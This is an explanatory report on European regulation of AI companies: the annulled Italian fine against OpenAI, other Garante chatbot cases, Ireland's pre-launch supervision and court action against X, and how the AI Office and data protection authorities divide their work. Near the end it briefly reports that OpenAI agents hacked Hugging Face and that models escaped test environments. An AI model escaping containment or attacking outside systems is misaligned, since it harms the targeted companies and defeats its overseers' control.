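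OpenAI reported the breach to Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 23 March, within the GDPR's 72-hour limit, assuming that the Irish authority would inform the others. But OpenAI did not set up its Irish company until the next day, so it had no establishment in the EU and should have notified the authority of every country where it had affected users. The Garante learned of the breach from the press. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine, describes these events.

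The Garante then examined ChatGPT as a whole. On 30 March, its president issued an emergency order that temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Besides the breach, the authority had four concerns:

- OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data.
- It seemed to have no legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
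- ChatGPT gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy. Other authorities opened their own investigations, and on 13 April the EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate them.

### Nine conditions for lifting the ban

On 11 April 2023, the Garante suspended the ban on nine conditions, most of them due by the end of the month:

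| Condition | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Explain training to users and to other people whose data it uses | Published a notice on its website |
| Let people who do not use ChatGPT object | Added an online form |
| Let people correct false data about them, or erase the data if correction is impossible | Accepted requests by form or email, and said it was still researching correction |
| Show users the privacy notice before they register | Added links to the home, login and registration pages |
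| Stop using the contract with users as the legal basis for training | Chose legitimate interest |
| Let users object to training on their conversations | Offered an opt-out form |
| Ask users their age and turn away minors | Refused children under 13 and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that they had a parent's permission |
| Present a plan for real age checks by 31 May and introduce them by 30 September | Hired the age-check company Yoti |
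| Run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante | Placed an interview and newspaper notices without the Garante's agreement |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the conditions due that month, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day, four weeks after the ban.

The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the ban with leading OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks. This is true of most of the changes, but ChatGPT users had been able to object to training on their conversations since its launch, and to do so through a form since February 2023. The new opt-out was for people who do not use ChatGPT, and OpenAI confirmed at a hearing that it introduced this only after the Garante intervened. Those people had the most to gain, because they had no account through which OpenAI could have informed them.

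OpenAI's age checks were less convincing. Users could let Yoti estimate their age from a selfie, scan an identity document or use a credit card, and Yoti told OpenAI only the result. The selfie estimates were off by an average of 1.79 years, so they could not reliably distinguish a 12-year-old from a 14-year-old. OpenAI's impact assessment for this system covered only users in Italy.

The information campaign caused the most trouble. On 15 May, the newspaper *La Repubblica* published an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and OpenAI placed notices in that paper and in *La Stampa*. It also prepared a video that it hoped to publish with the Garante. Three days later, the Garante objected that it had agreed to none of this. OpenAI offered to add messages on national television and radio, but in June the Garante judged the plans inadequate. OpenAI later called the episode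 a misunderstanding and said it had no marketing department at the time.

### The charges and the €15 million fine

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT's return and sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024. All the charges except the one about the information campaign concerned OpenAI's conduct up to 30 March 2023. OpenAI answered in writing in March and at a hearing in April.

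OpenAI and the Garante disagreed about when the GDPR began to apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research preview, without expecting it to become a consumer product, and that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU had discovered the service and begun to use it. The Garante replied that the GDPR's application depends on whether a company intends to offer a service to people in the EU. It concluded that OpenAI's duties began on the day of the launch, because the company had put a free, simple product online for the whole world. The Garante did not claim jurisdiction over the earlier period, when OpenAI had collected web data and trained the first models in the United States.

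The Garante decided the case on 2 November 2024 and published the result on 20 December. It found five violations:

- OpenAI could not prove that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT. By its own account, it completed the first draft of its legitimate interest assessment on 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch.
- Its privacy notice was in English only and hard to find, and did not mention training. It referred to "improving" the services, which the Garante considered too vague. OpenAI pointed to 170 articles and research papers on its website, but the Garante saw no reason why an ordinary person would have read them.
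- It had no system to check users' ages or to confirm that parents had agreed.
- It had not notified the Garante of the data breach.
- It had not carried out the information campaign as ordered.

On training, the Garante found only that OpenAI had not documented its choice of legitimate interest as a legal basis in time. It left the question of whether that choice was valid to Ireland's data protection authority. It also referred the charge that ChatGPT produced false statements about people to the Irish authority, because that problem was continuing. It dropped a charge about children's consent because OpenAI did not rely on consent.

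The Garante fined OpenAI €9 million for failings in its legal basis, privacy notice and age checks together, €320,000 for the unreported breach and €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, for the badly run publicity campaign. It considered the campaign failure serious because it had made the campaign a condition for ChatGPT's return, and because most people whose data OpenAI had scraped had no other way to find out that it had done so.

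The total fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover of roughly €948 million. The GDPR's 4% limit would have allowed about €38 million. The Garante found OpenAI grossly negligent. It noted that 1.8 million people in Italy had used ChatGPT in March 2023, and that the training data might include information about the entire Italian population. It treated the changes made since the ban as a mitigating factor.

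The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, to explain how ChatGPT works and how people can object to the use of their data or have it erased. OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court.

### Why the Rome court annulled the decision

The appeal automatically suspended the order for a new campaign. In March 2025, the court also suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision. The reasons became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land (2026).

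OpenAI had raised ten objections, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) needed only one of them, which was that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. Its reasoning depends on the order of events:

1. On 24 March 2023, OpenAI founded OpenAI Ireland.
2. On 26 January 2024, the Garante sent its formal charges. The court accepted that it was entitled to do so, because OpenAI did not yet have a recognised EU establishment and therefore had no lead authority.
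3. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's authority formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment and so became its lead authority under the GDPR's one-stop-shop.
4. On 2 November 2024, the Garante imposed the fine.

The GDPR does not say what happens when a company acquires a lead authority in the middle of a case. The EDPB addressed this in Opinion 8/2019, at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. If a company creates its main or only EU establishment during a case, the one-stop-shop applies from then on. The authority handling the case must transfer it to the new lead authority, which continues it in cooperation with the others. The competent authority can change in this way until there is a final decision. The EDPB chose this cut-off to reduce the risk that two authorities, or none, would consider themselves responsible.

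The court treated the opinion as authoritative guidance, although it is not binding legislation. It concluded that the Garante should have transferred the case to Dublin in February 2024, as several other authorities investigating OpenAI had done.

The Garante made two arguments in its defence, the first being that Opinion 8/2019 covers only continuing or repeated infringements. The Garante cited the EDPB's statement that the questions it was answering concerned "mainly" such infringements. In the Garante's view, OpenAI had completed the five infringements before 15 February 2024, so they remained a matter for Italy.

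The court rejected this argument. It found no basis in the GDPR for the Garante's distinction and reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only". The EDPB had used the word because a company is more likely to move during a long infringement than during a short one. The distinction would also force a court to examine the infringement in detail before deciding which authority could investigate it, and could split one case between several authorities, as happened here when the Garante kept some charges and sent others to Ireland.

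The Garante's decision shows how uncertain the distinction is, although the court did not mention this. When explaining why it was competent, the Garante treated the failures over the legal basis, privacy notice and age checks as complete on 30 November 2022. When calculating the fine, it described them as lasting until 30 March 2023 and ending only because of its emergency order.

The Garante also argued that an authority must apply the law in force when the infringement took place. At that time, OpenAI had no lead authority. The court answered that this principle concerns changes in the law, and the law had not changed, since the GDPR had applied throughout. The facts had changed, because OpenAI now had an establishment in Ireland, and the EDPB had already said what follows from that.

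The court also found that the fine did not fall under any of the exceptions that let an authority act without being the lead. Such an authority may handle a case that concerns only an establishment in its own country or affects people only there, take urgent provisional measures, or step in if the lead authority declines the case.

The judgment's reading of Opinion 8/2019 is sound, but the rule gives companies under investigation a reason to open an office in a country whose authority they prefer. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives, and the evidence is ambiguous. OpenAI founded its Irish company four days after the breach, but told the Garante that it had already been preparing to do so. In December 2023, long after the Garante began investigating but before it sent the formal charges, OpenAI published the privacy policy that took effect on 15 February 2024.

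### What the judgment left standing

The court did not examine OpenAI's other nine objections, including those on the legal basis for training, the privacy notice, the age checks and the date from which the GDPR applied. It annulled the Garante's findings without deciding whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully, so neither side can cite the case as evidence on that question. The court ordered each side to bear its own costs because the questions were new.

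*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, calls the ruling a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. This is true of the fine and the campaign, since OpenAI no longer has to pay one or run the other. It is less true of the legal questions, because Ireland's authority can still decide them and, under Opinion 8/2019, can use the evidence the Garante collected.

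The Garante's most effective measures, the emergency ban of March 2023 and the nine conditions, survived the judgment. OpenAI challenged only the decision of November 2024, and under the EDPB's opinion a later change of lead authority does not invalidate what another authority lawfully did before. The measures did not settle the law, because OpenAI complied with most of the conditions instead of contesting them in court.

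It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed. In March 2026, it said it could not assess an appeal until it had read the court's reasons. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends with the annulment, and no appeal appears to have become public by early December 2026. An appeal could still be pending, since parties do not always announce them.

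An appeal would go to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, which has reversed the Rome court in a privacy case before. GALA's *Enel vs Garante case* describes how the Court of Cassation overturned the annulment of a fine of more than €26 million against the energy company Enel. That dispute concerned the deadline for notifying charges, so it doesn't help much in predicting how the court would rule on the one-stop-shop. If the Garante won, a court would still have to consider OpenAI's other objections before the fine could stand.

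### Replika, DeepSeek and Character.AI

The Garante's other chatbot cases concern companies that had no EU establishment at the time, so no lead authority stood in its way:

| Service | Emergency order | Fine | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika (Luka, United States) | February 2023 | €5 million, April 2025 | No court ruling found; further investigation possible |
| DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | None known | Ban still in force in March 2026 |
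| Character.AI (Character Technologies, United States) | None known | €158,000, July 2026 | No court ruling found |

Replika offers users a virtual companion that can act as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. The Garante blocked it on 2 February 2023, almost two months before it acted against ChatGPT. According to the EDPB's summary of the fine, dated 10 April 2025, Replika's developer, Luka, had not identified a legal basis for its processing by the time of the ban, and its privacy policy was inadequate. It also had no age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors. Luka later introduced age checks, but the Garante's technical tests found several flaws in them. The Garante therefore ordered Luka to bring its processing into line with the GDPR, in addition to fining it.

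These findings closely resemble those against OpenAI. The Garante left the question of which legal bases apply throughout the life of the AI system behind Replika to a separate investigation. It has therefore fined two chatbot companies for failing to choose a legal basis in time, without deciding in either case whether legitimate interest can justify training.

The DeepSeek case began in January 2025, when the Chinese company's chatbot suddenly became popular worldwide. The Garante asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, whether they stored it in China, and whether they used it to train their models. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante considered this reply wholly inadequate. On 30 January, it prohibited them from processing the data of people in Italy and opened an investigation.

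According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the ban was still in force in March 2026 and had effectively excluded DeepSeek from the Italian market. The Garante had used the same kind of order against OpenAI, which wanted to return to Italy and therefore negotiated. The order did not put the same pressure on DeepSeek, which denied that the GDPR applied to it.

The order binds only the Chinese companies, and DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so an Italian company can still run a copy of the models on its own servers.

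Character.AI lets users, including minors, create virtual characters and chat with them. The Garante began the investigation on its own initiative and announced the fine on 9 July 2026. According to the news agency Radiocor, the Garante found shortcomings in the privacy notice, the safeguards for minors and the age checks. Character Technologies was also late in carrying out its data protection impact assessment and appointing an EU representative.

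The GDPR requires most companies that offer services in the EU from outside it to appoint a representative there. The representative is a contact for authorities and the public but does not count as an establishment, so appointing one does not trigger the one-stop-shop.

The €158,000 fine against Character Technologies was small compared with those against OpenAI and Luka, and is unlikely to deter a company with millions of users. Radiocor's report does not explain how the fine was calculated. A likely reason for the small amount is that the Garante accused the company of doing some things late or badly, and did not report a missing legal basis. The company's turnover would also have mattered.

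The Rome judgment does not seem to put the fines against Luka and Character Technologies at risk. The court's reasoning applies only to companies that had an EU establishment before the Garante made its final decision. Both companies could still challenge their fines on other grounds, such as the amount or the findings.

### What can the Garante still do about a company based in Ireland?

The Garante can still use its urgent powers under the GDPR against a company whose lead authority is in Dublin. It needs another basis to fine such a company, and it found one in November 2026, when it fined Meta €805 million.

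The case concerned a feature of the Facebook app for Android that suggests posting photos and videos from the user's phone. imgpress' *Facebook* (2026) reports that the Garante found that Meta had accessed the pictures without specific consent or adequate information. Meta argued that only Ireland's authority could decide the case. The Garante replied that it was applying Article 122 of Italy's privacy code, which implements the EU's ePrivacy Directive. That directive protects information stored on people's devices and has no one-stop-shop, so each national authority enforces it in its own country.

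The same basis could apply to a chatbot app that reads photos, contacts or files on a phone without valid consent. It would not cover a company scraping websites for training data, because scraping does not read anything on a user's device.

The Meta decision did not concern AI training, and Meta denies using the pictures for it. The Garante intends to examine separately a feature launched in 2026 that processes pictures from users' phones in the cloud. Under Article 122, the Garante can investigate how Meta obtains those pictures. But the GDPR governs what Meta does with them afterwards, including any training, and the lead authority for that is in Dublin.

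## What has Ireland's data protection authority achieved with the largest AI companies?

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has changed or delayed the AI plans of several of the world's largest technology companies, mostly by reviewing them before launch. It also took X to court over the training of its chatbot. In December 2026, several companies promised the commission they would not train models on private messages. However, it does not appear to have issued a formal decision on whether any company trained a general-purpose model lawfully.

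### Why so many cases end in Dublin

Many American technology companies opened their European headquarters in Ireland long before the GDPR, attracted by low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce. The GDPR's one-stop-shop made the Irish authority responsible for their cross-border processing. Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and OpenAI among the companies the Irish authority leads on. The authority also leads on LinkedIn and X. France's CNIL leads on Mistral, whose headquarters are in Paris.

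The Irish authority is small for this role. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and €29.12 million in funding for the year. It received 16,160 new cases, 45% more than in 2024. The same staff also deal with Irish schools, hospitals, supermarkets and sports clubs.

### How supervision works

A supervision team talks to companies about products they have not yet launched. Privacy Laws & Business' *New responsibilities increase DPA workloads* notes that this team works independently of the staff who handle complaints or conduct inquiries. Taking part is voluntary, since the GDPR requires a company to consult the authority only if a high risk remains despite its safeguards. A typical case runs as follows:

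1. The company describes the planned product and sends its data protection impact assessment and other documents.
2. The team asks questions and may request a demonstration. OpenAI, for example, showed it the technical workings of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks such as booking a restaurant.
3. The team recommends changes, and the company decides whether to make them.
4. The company launches the product. The authority does not approve it and can still act against it later.
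5. In riskier cases, the company must report afterwards on how well its safeguards work.

If recommendations fail, the authority can ask the company to pause, or it can open a formal inquiry or go to court. An inquiry can end in a fine or an order to change the processing.

The Data Protection Commission (2026) reported in September 2026 that it dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, including language models, facial recognition, age checks and agents. Most of these cases ended in recommendations. Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, cites a deputy commissioner's statement that AI accounts for 25% of the authority's contacts with companies, and generative AI for 79% of those AI contacts.

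The most common problem was transparency. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) says it came up in 72% of the supervision team's "decisions", which must mean recommendations, since the team does not issue decisions. Some companies had a reason for saying little. For example, criminals might evade a fraud detection tool if they knew how it worked. But the authority insists that a company cannot make up for a missing notice by informing people after it has processed their data, which is a problem for any developer that informs people only after training.

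The authority's other main concern was how companies use legitimate interest as a legal basis for training. In April 2026, one of its commissioners said it can review whether a company has correctly weighed its interests against people's rights (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*).

By mid-2025, the authority had made 97 recommendations to companies including Google, Apple, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, according to the Data Protection Commission's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025). Commissioner Dale Sunderland said in May 2026 that companies had mostly accepted its recommendations (Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'* (2026)). Neither statement shows how much the recommendations mattered, and the cases in the annual report for 2025 vary a lot:

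| Plan | Company informs authority | Start | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta trains on adults' public posts | March 2024 | May 2025 | Longer notice, easier objections, more filtering |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT Agent | February 2025 | July 2025 | Clearer notices, including a warning to monitor the agent |
| LinkedIn trains on members' data | March 2025 | November 2025 | Less data from a shorter period, better protection of minors, filters for sensitive pages such as trade union groups |
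| Etsy launches a customer service chatbot | March 2025 (talks with the authority) | September 2025 | Link to an explanation, stated retention periods |

LinkedIn's changes went furthest, because the company gave up some of the data it had wanted. Etsy and OpenAI mostly changed what they tell users. Those changes are useful, but a better link in a privacy notice counts as a successful case just as a smaller training set does.

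### Meta's pause

Meta told the authority in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The authority raised several concerns and asked Meta to wait. Meta agreed in June, less than two weeks before it had intended to start.

During the pause, the authority asked the EDPB for its December 2024 opinion on AI models. Its aim, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI*, was a harmonised position across Europe. Meta sent new documents in February 2025 and resumed its plan that May on changed terms:

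- It notified all users in 2024 and again in 2025, and gave them more time to respond.
- It simplified the objection form and made it work inside its apps and in every European country.
- It told users how to switch all their old posts from public to private, which keeps them out of the training data.
- It improved the removal of identifying details and the filtering of both the training data and the model's answers.

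Under these conditions, Meta still trained on the same kind of posts as in its original proposal, relied on legitimate interest, and used everyone's public posts unless they objected. The Cross-Border Data Forum's view that the conditions "bore little resemblance" to that proposal is therefore too generous. Users gained a delay of almost a year and an objection form that worked. People without accounts who appear in a friend's post gained less, because Meta could not notify them, though the filters may help them.

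The authority says it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's training. But when the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop the training, it counted the authority's decision not to intervene as a point in Meta's favour. A company can therefore benefit in court from having talked to the authority, even if the authority has not ruled on its plan.

Meta has to report on its safeguards once it finishes a training run with European data. LinkedIn's equivalent report was due within five months of the start of training, so by about April 2026. The authority does not appear to have published either report, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the filters work.

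### The High Court case against X

On 7 May 2024, X began using its European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. X did not introduce an opt-out until July. In early August, the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin to stop the training.

Ireland's data protection authority used section 134 of the country's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets a court suspend, restrict or prohibit processing when people's rights need urgent protection. William Fry's *Firm but fair* identifies this as the authority's first use of the power. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had done anything similar in an AI case.

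On 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. The case ended on 4 September, when X made that undertaking permanent. The authority got a binding result in about a month, much less time than a formal inquiry takes. Because X gave its undertaking in court proceedings, breaking it would be riskier than breaking a promise made in a meeting with the regulator.

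The undertaking covered only about twelve weeks of posts, and the court never ruled on whether X had a valid legal basis for using them. In April 2025, the authority opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok, which raises the same question. The court case probably had its greatest effect on other companies, which now know that the authority will go to court if a company starts training without adequate safeguards. Sunderland cited X as an example in May 2026.

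### Private messages and AI agents

An agent with access to someone's email can read messages from people who have never used the agent. Suppose Anna emails her brother about her heart surgery, and he has connected an agent to his inbox. She doesn't know about the agent, so she has no reason to object to the company behind it.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several companies that had planned to train their models on private messages accessed through such tools have now committed not to. The authority had been talking to them for some weeks. It calls such training a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users, and says that it "is not compliant with the GDPR".

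This is the authority's most significant result on AI training so far. The authority went further than it had with Meta and LinkedIn, where it helped set the terms of the training but did not decide whether that training was lawful. It also acted at the right time, because a developer can't reliably remove Anna's email from a finished model, and an output filter would only hide it.

But the public knows little about the commitments:

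- The authority did not name the companies, and neither did Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*. Anna's brother cannot check whether his agent's provider is one of them.
- It did not say which article of the GDPR such training would breach. A company that disagrees has no decision to appeal against, and a company elsewhere in Europe has no reasoning to follow.
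- Several companies also made commitments about sensitive data, such as health records in a connected app, but talks on this are continuing. For now, the authority's position is that companies may train on such data only if they fully comply with the GDPR, which was already the law.
- The commitments concern training. The agent may still read Anna's email to sort her brother's inbox, and the authority is still assessing other data protection issues with agents.

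The statement does not seem to cover what people type into a chatbot either, because it describes private communications as services such as email and direct messaging. The authority reminds users that they can opt out of training and advises them to read the companies' policies.

### The formal inquiries

The authority has announced two formal inquiries into how companies trained AI models. A further inquiry into X concerns sexualised images that Grok generated.

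| Company | Opened | Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | September 2024 | Did Google carry out the required impact assessment before it used Europeans' data to develop its language model PaLM 2? | No decision found |
| X | April 2025 | Was the use of public posts to train Grok lawful and transparent, and did it respect purpose limitation? | No decision found |

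The Google inquiry is narrow. If Google did not carry out a required assessment, the authority could fine it up to 2% of its worldwide turnover, or about $7 billion based on its parent company Alphabet's 2024 revenue. Even then, the decision might not settle whether Google was allowed to use the data. It would also come late for PaLM 2, which Google had begun to replace with Gemini nine months before the inquiry opened. The authority's 2025 annual report does not list the case among the large inquiries that ended or reached a key stage that year.

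The X inquiry matters more for other developers because it covers whether the training itself was lawful. X answered several rounds of questions in 2025, but the authority was still gathering information at the end of the year.

Italy's Garante referred questions about OpenAI's legal basis and ChatGPT's false statements about people to the authority, but the authority does not appear to have announced a formal inquiry into OpenAI's training. Outsiders can't tell how much progress it has made on these questions, which matter to many more people than any single complaint.

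### Promises or penalties?

Critics object that the rest of the market cannot learn from private recommendations what the law requires. The Cross-Border Data Forum accepts that the Irish authority improved specific products, but distinguishes this from formal enforcement, which sets precedents. A small developer in Lyon cannot read what the authority told Google, though it can read the EDPB's opinion and the authority's September 2026 report, which is partly meant as guidance for companies. These help with documents and notices, but they don't show how the authority would rule on a disputed case.

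The authority has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, none of it for training an AI model. In 2025 it collected only €125,000, from a single fine on a Dublin education body. The small sum collected makes the authority look weaker than it is, because Irish law requires a court to confirm each fine before the authority can collect it, and large companies usually appeal. TikTok, for example, is challenging the €530 million fine it received in 2025 for sending European users' data to China. Even so, a company that expects to argue for years before it pays has less reason to fear a fine. The money goes to the Irish state, so the authority gains nothing financially from choosing fines over talks.

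The authority replies that talking to companies early changes products before they can do harm. Sunderland says the aim is to find "red lines" and significant risks before a product "hits the market". The timing of cases so far supports him, since LinkedIn changed its plan within eight months, while the Google inquiry has been open for more than two years. Formal cases can also last far longer than developers take to replace their models. After someone complained about access to personal data they had requested from Meta in 2018, the authority did not send Meta a preliminary draft decision until October 2025, and Meta challenged the draft in court two months later.

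Authorities elsewhere have also achieved little with their fines. In March 2026, the court in Rome annulled the fine against OpenAI, and in the same week a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon over targeted advertising, although it largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR. According to Slaughter and May's *To enforce or not*, authorities in the UK and Europe have fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI more than €90 million in total, and litigation over the British fine was continuing.

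Early engagement has its own weakness because the authority relies heavily on what companies tell it. During the inquiry that led to its fine, TikTok said that it did not store European users' data on servers in China, but in April 2025 it admitted that it had stored some there. Companies could also give wrong information in voluntary talks. The authority can reduce this risk by asking for demonstrations, as it did with OpenAI, and by inspecting offices, as it did with TikTok in November 2025.

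Most of the evidence for early engagement also comes from the authority, which entered this work for an international award in the "Innovation" category. The companies would probably have made some of the changes anyway, to avoid complaints or bad publicity. The evidence is strongest where a company gave up something it wanted. Meta lost almost a year, LinkedIn used less data, X stopped using three months of posts, and the companies behind the December commitments lost a source of training data they had planned to use.

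The authority could keep reviewing products before launch and also finish the X inquiry, so that companies and users would know whether a platform can lawfully train on public posts. Companies could still appeal, but they would have to argue against published reasons. The authority may not have enough staff to do both well. In May 2026, Sunderland said that GDPR work remained its top priority and that it needed more staff and technical expertise, as it was about to take on new duties under the AI Act.

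## Who supervises a general-purpose model when both laws apply?

Several supervisors can investigate the same general-purpose model. The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on these models, while data protection authorities, such as Ireland's, enforce the GDPR. Neither can overrule the other, and EU law has no detailed procedure for cases that involve both laws. Authorities have a general duty to cooperate, which the Court of Justice explained in 2023, but no court has decided what that duty requires of the AI Office.

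### Which authority handles what

The division depends on whether a question concerns the model, a product built on it, or personal data:

| Matter | Supervisor | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model's documentation, training summary and systemic risks | AI Office | Article 88 AI Act |
| A chatbot run by the model's own developer, such as ChatGPT | AI Office | Article 75 AI Act |
| A chatbot built into a very large platform, such as Grok on X | AI Office | Article 75 AI Act |
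| A recruitment tool that another firm built on the model | National market surveillance authority | Article 74 AI Act |
| A bank's credit scoring tool | Usually the financial supervisor | Article 74 AI Act |
| An EU institution's use of AI | European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) | Article 74 AI Act |
| Personal data in any of these, except at EU institutions | Data protection authorities | GDPR |

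Under Article 88 of the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities may ask the Commission to use its exclusive powers over models. For example, if an authority investigating a recruitment tool cannot get information about the underlying model from the model's developer, the AI Office can enforce access and must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days.

Data protection authorities also have some duties under the AI Act. For high-risk systems used in policing, migration, the courts and elections, each member state must appoint as supervisor either its data protection authority or another body with the same guarantees of independence. The EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions under both the AI Act and data protection law. If the European Parliament used a chatbot to sort job applications, the EDPS would supervise that use, and the AI Office would still supervise the model.

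### Products that a company builds on its own model

The original Article 75 gave the AI Office powers over an AI system if the same provider had developed the system and the model behind it. It did not expressly remove those systems from national authorities. The AI Omnibus did so, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August 2026. The AI Office alone now enforces the AI Act for two groups of systems:

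- systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on the model of another company in the same group
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever developed the model

The extension to company groups matters for Grok because xAI develops the model and a related company runs X. The first category has exceptions, including AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI in critical infrastructure, and certain systems from police forces, border authorities and banks.

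Customers stay under national supervision unless they belong to the provider's group. If a hospital uses ChatGPT, its national authority supervises the hospital and the AI Office supervises OpenAI. A national authority that suspects OpenAI of breaking the AI Act can ask the AI Office to look into it. The office then has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why.

The AI Office can question staff, enter and seal business premises, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. It can also end a case by making a company's promises binding. It must publish such decisions, including the company's name and the main content, whereas the Irish data protection authority keeps most of its recommendations to companies private.

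The new rules also give people a way to complain. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain about a breach of the Act to a market surveillance authority, and the AI Office has that role for ChatGPT. Anna, whose forum post a developer scraped, could therefore report that ChatGPT did not tell her she was talking to a machine. She still cannot complain to the AI Office about how a provider documented its model, and she would need the GDPR to get her post removed.

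According to the law firm Reed Smith, the EDPB and the EDPS questioned whether national authorities could still act independently if the AI Office had so much responsibility, and called for close coordination with data protection authorities where privacy is at risk. The adopted Article 75 requires the AI Office to consult "the authorities involved in the application of this Regulation", where appropriate. That group does not clearly include data protection authorities without a role under the AI Act. The EDPB and the EDPS also wanted the article itself to exclude EU institutions' own systems, but the legislators left that exclusion in a recital.

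### What Article 77 lets a data protection authority request

Article 77 of the AI Act originally let bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, request documentation about high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The amended article lets them request any information or documentation that exists under the AI Act, if they need it for their work.

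Rights bodies request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the company if necessary and hand them over without undue delay. If the documents do not settle whether a high-risk system has infringed someone's rights, the rights body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. In EDPB (2026), the data protection authorities asked legislators to clarify that the market surveillance authority only passes requests on, and that the data protection authorities' independence and powers are unaffected. The European Parliament and Council then added a sentence protecting those powers.

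It is less clear whether the Irish authority can use Article 77 against the AI Office. It has a good argument that it can for ChatGPT as a product, because a recital gives the AI Office "the same role and responsibility" as a market surveillance authority for the systems it supervises. The argument is weaker for the model behind ChatGPT, because the AI Office supervises models under a separate chapter and does not act as a market surveillance authority there.

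Under another new provision, information that the AI Office collects about systems may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. OpenAI could argue that this prevents the office from giving its files to a data protection authority for a GDPR case. The Irish authority could reply that Article 77 is part of the AI Act, so sharing files under that article serves the Act's purposes. Until the point is settled, the authority would do better to request the documents from OpenAI under the GDPR.

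### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office was talking to providers before it gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The European Commission describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice, and they resemble the Irish authority's talks with companies before a launch. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the dialogues may intensify after August, and the office may use its formal powers if they fail.

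The AI Office quickly took its first formal step, sending requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients and gives the date as 1 September. Mätzler's date is more reliable because his firm represents model providers in the EU and saw the process first-hand, though there may have been more than one round of requests.

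The office called each letter a "simple request for information". For AI systems, the AI Omnibus defines a simple request as one that a company may decline to answer, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Companies that don't answer risk a binding request, so few are likely to refuse.

The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on others' models. Its new lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, specialises in the verification and control of AI-enabled systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

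The most difficult case so far, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, happened in July, before the office had its powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating the hack, along with similar incidents at Anthropic, and that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment.

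The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, so a company could argue that an unreleased model is exempt even when it attacks someone else's servers. The AI Office could reply that an attack on an outside company is no longer a test, and that providers must notify the Commission of their most advanced models while still developing them. The GDPR has no exemption for unreleased products, so if the model copied personal data during the attack, a data protection authority could investigate even if the AI Act did not apply.

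The office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit. The AI Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the EU budget. It also lets the office charge companies the cost of establishing that they broke the rules on AI systems.

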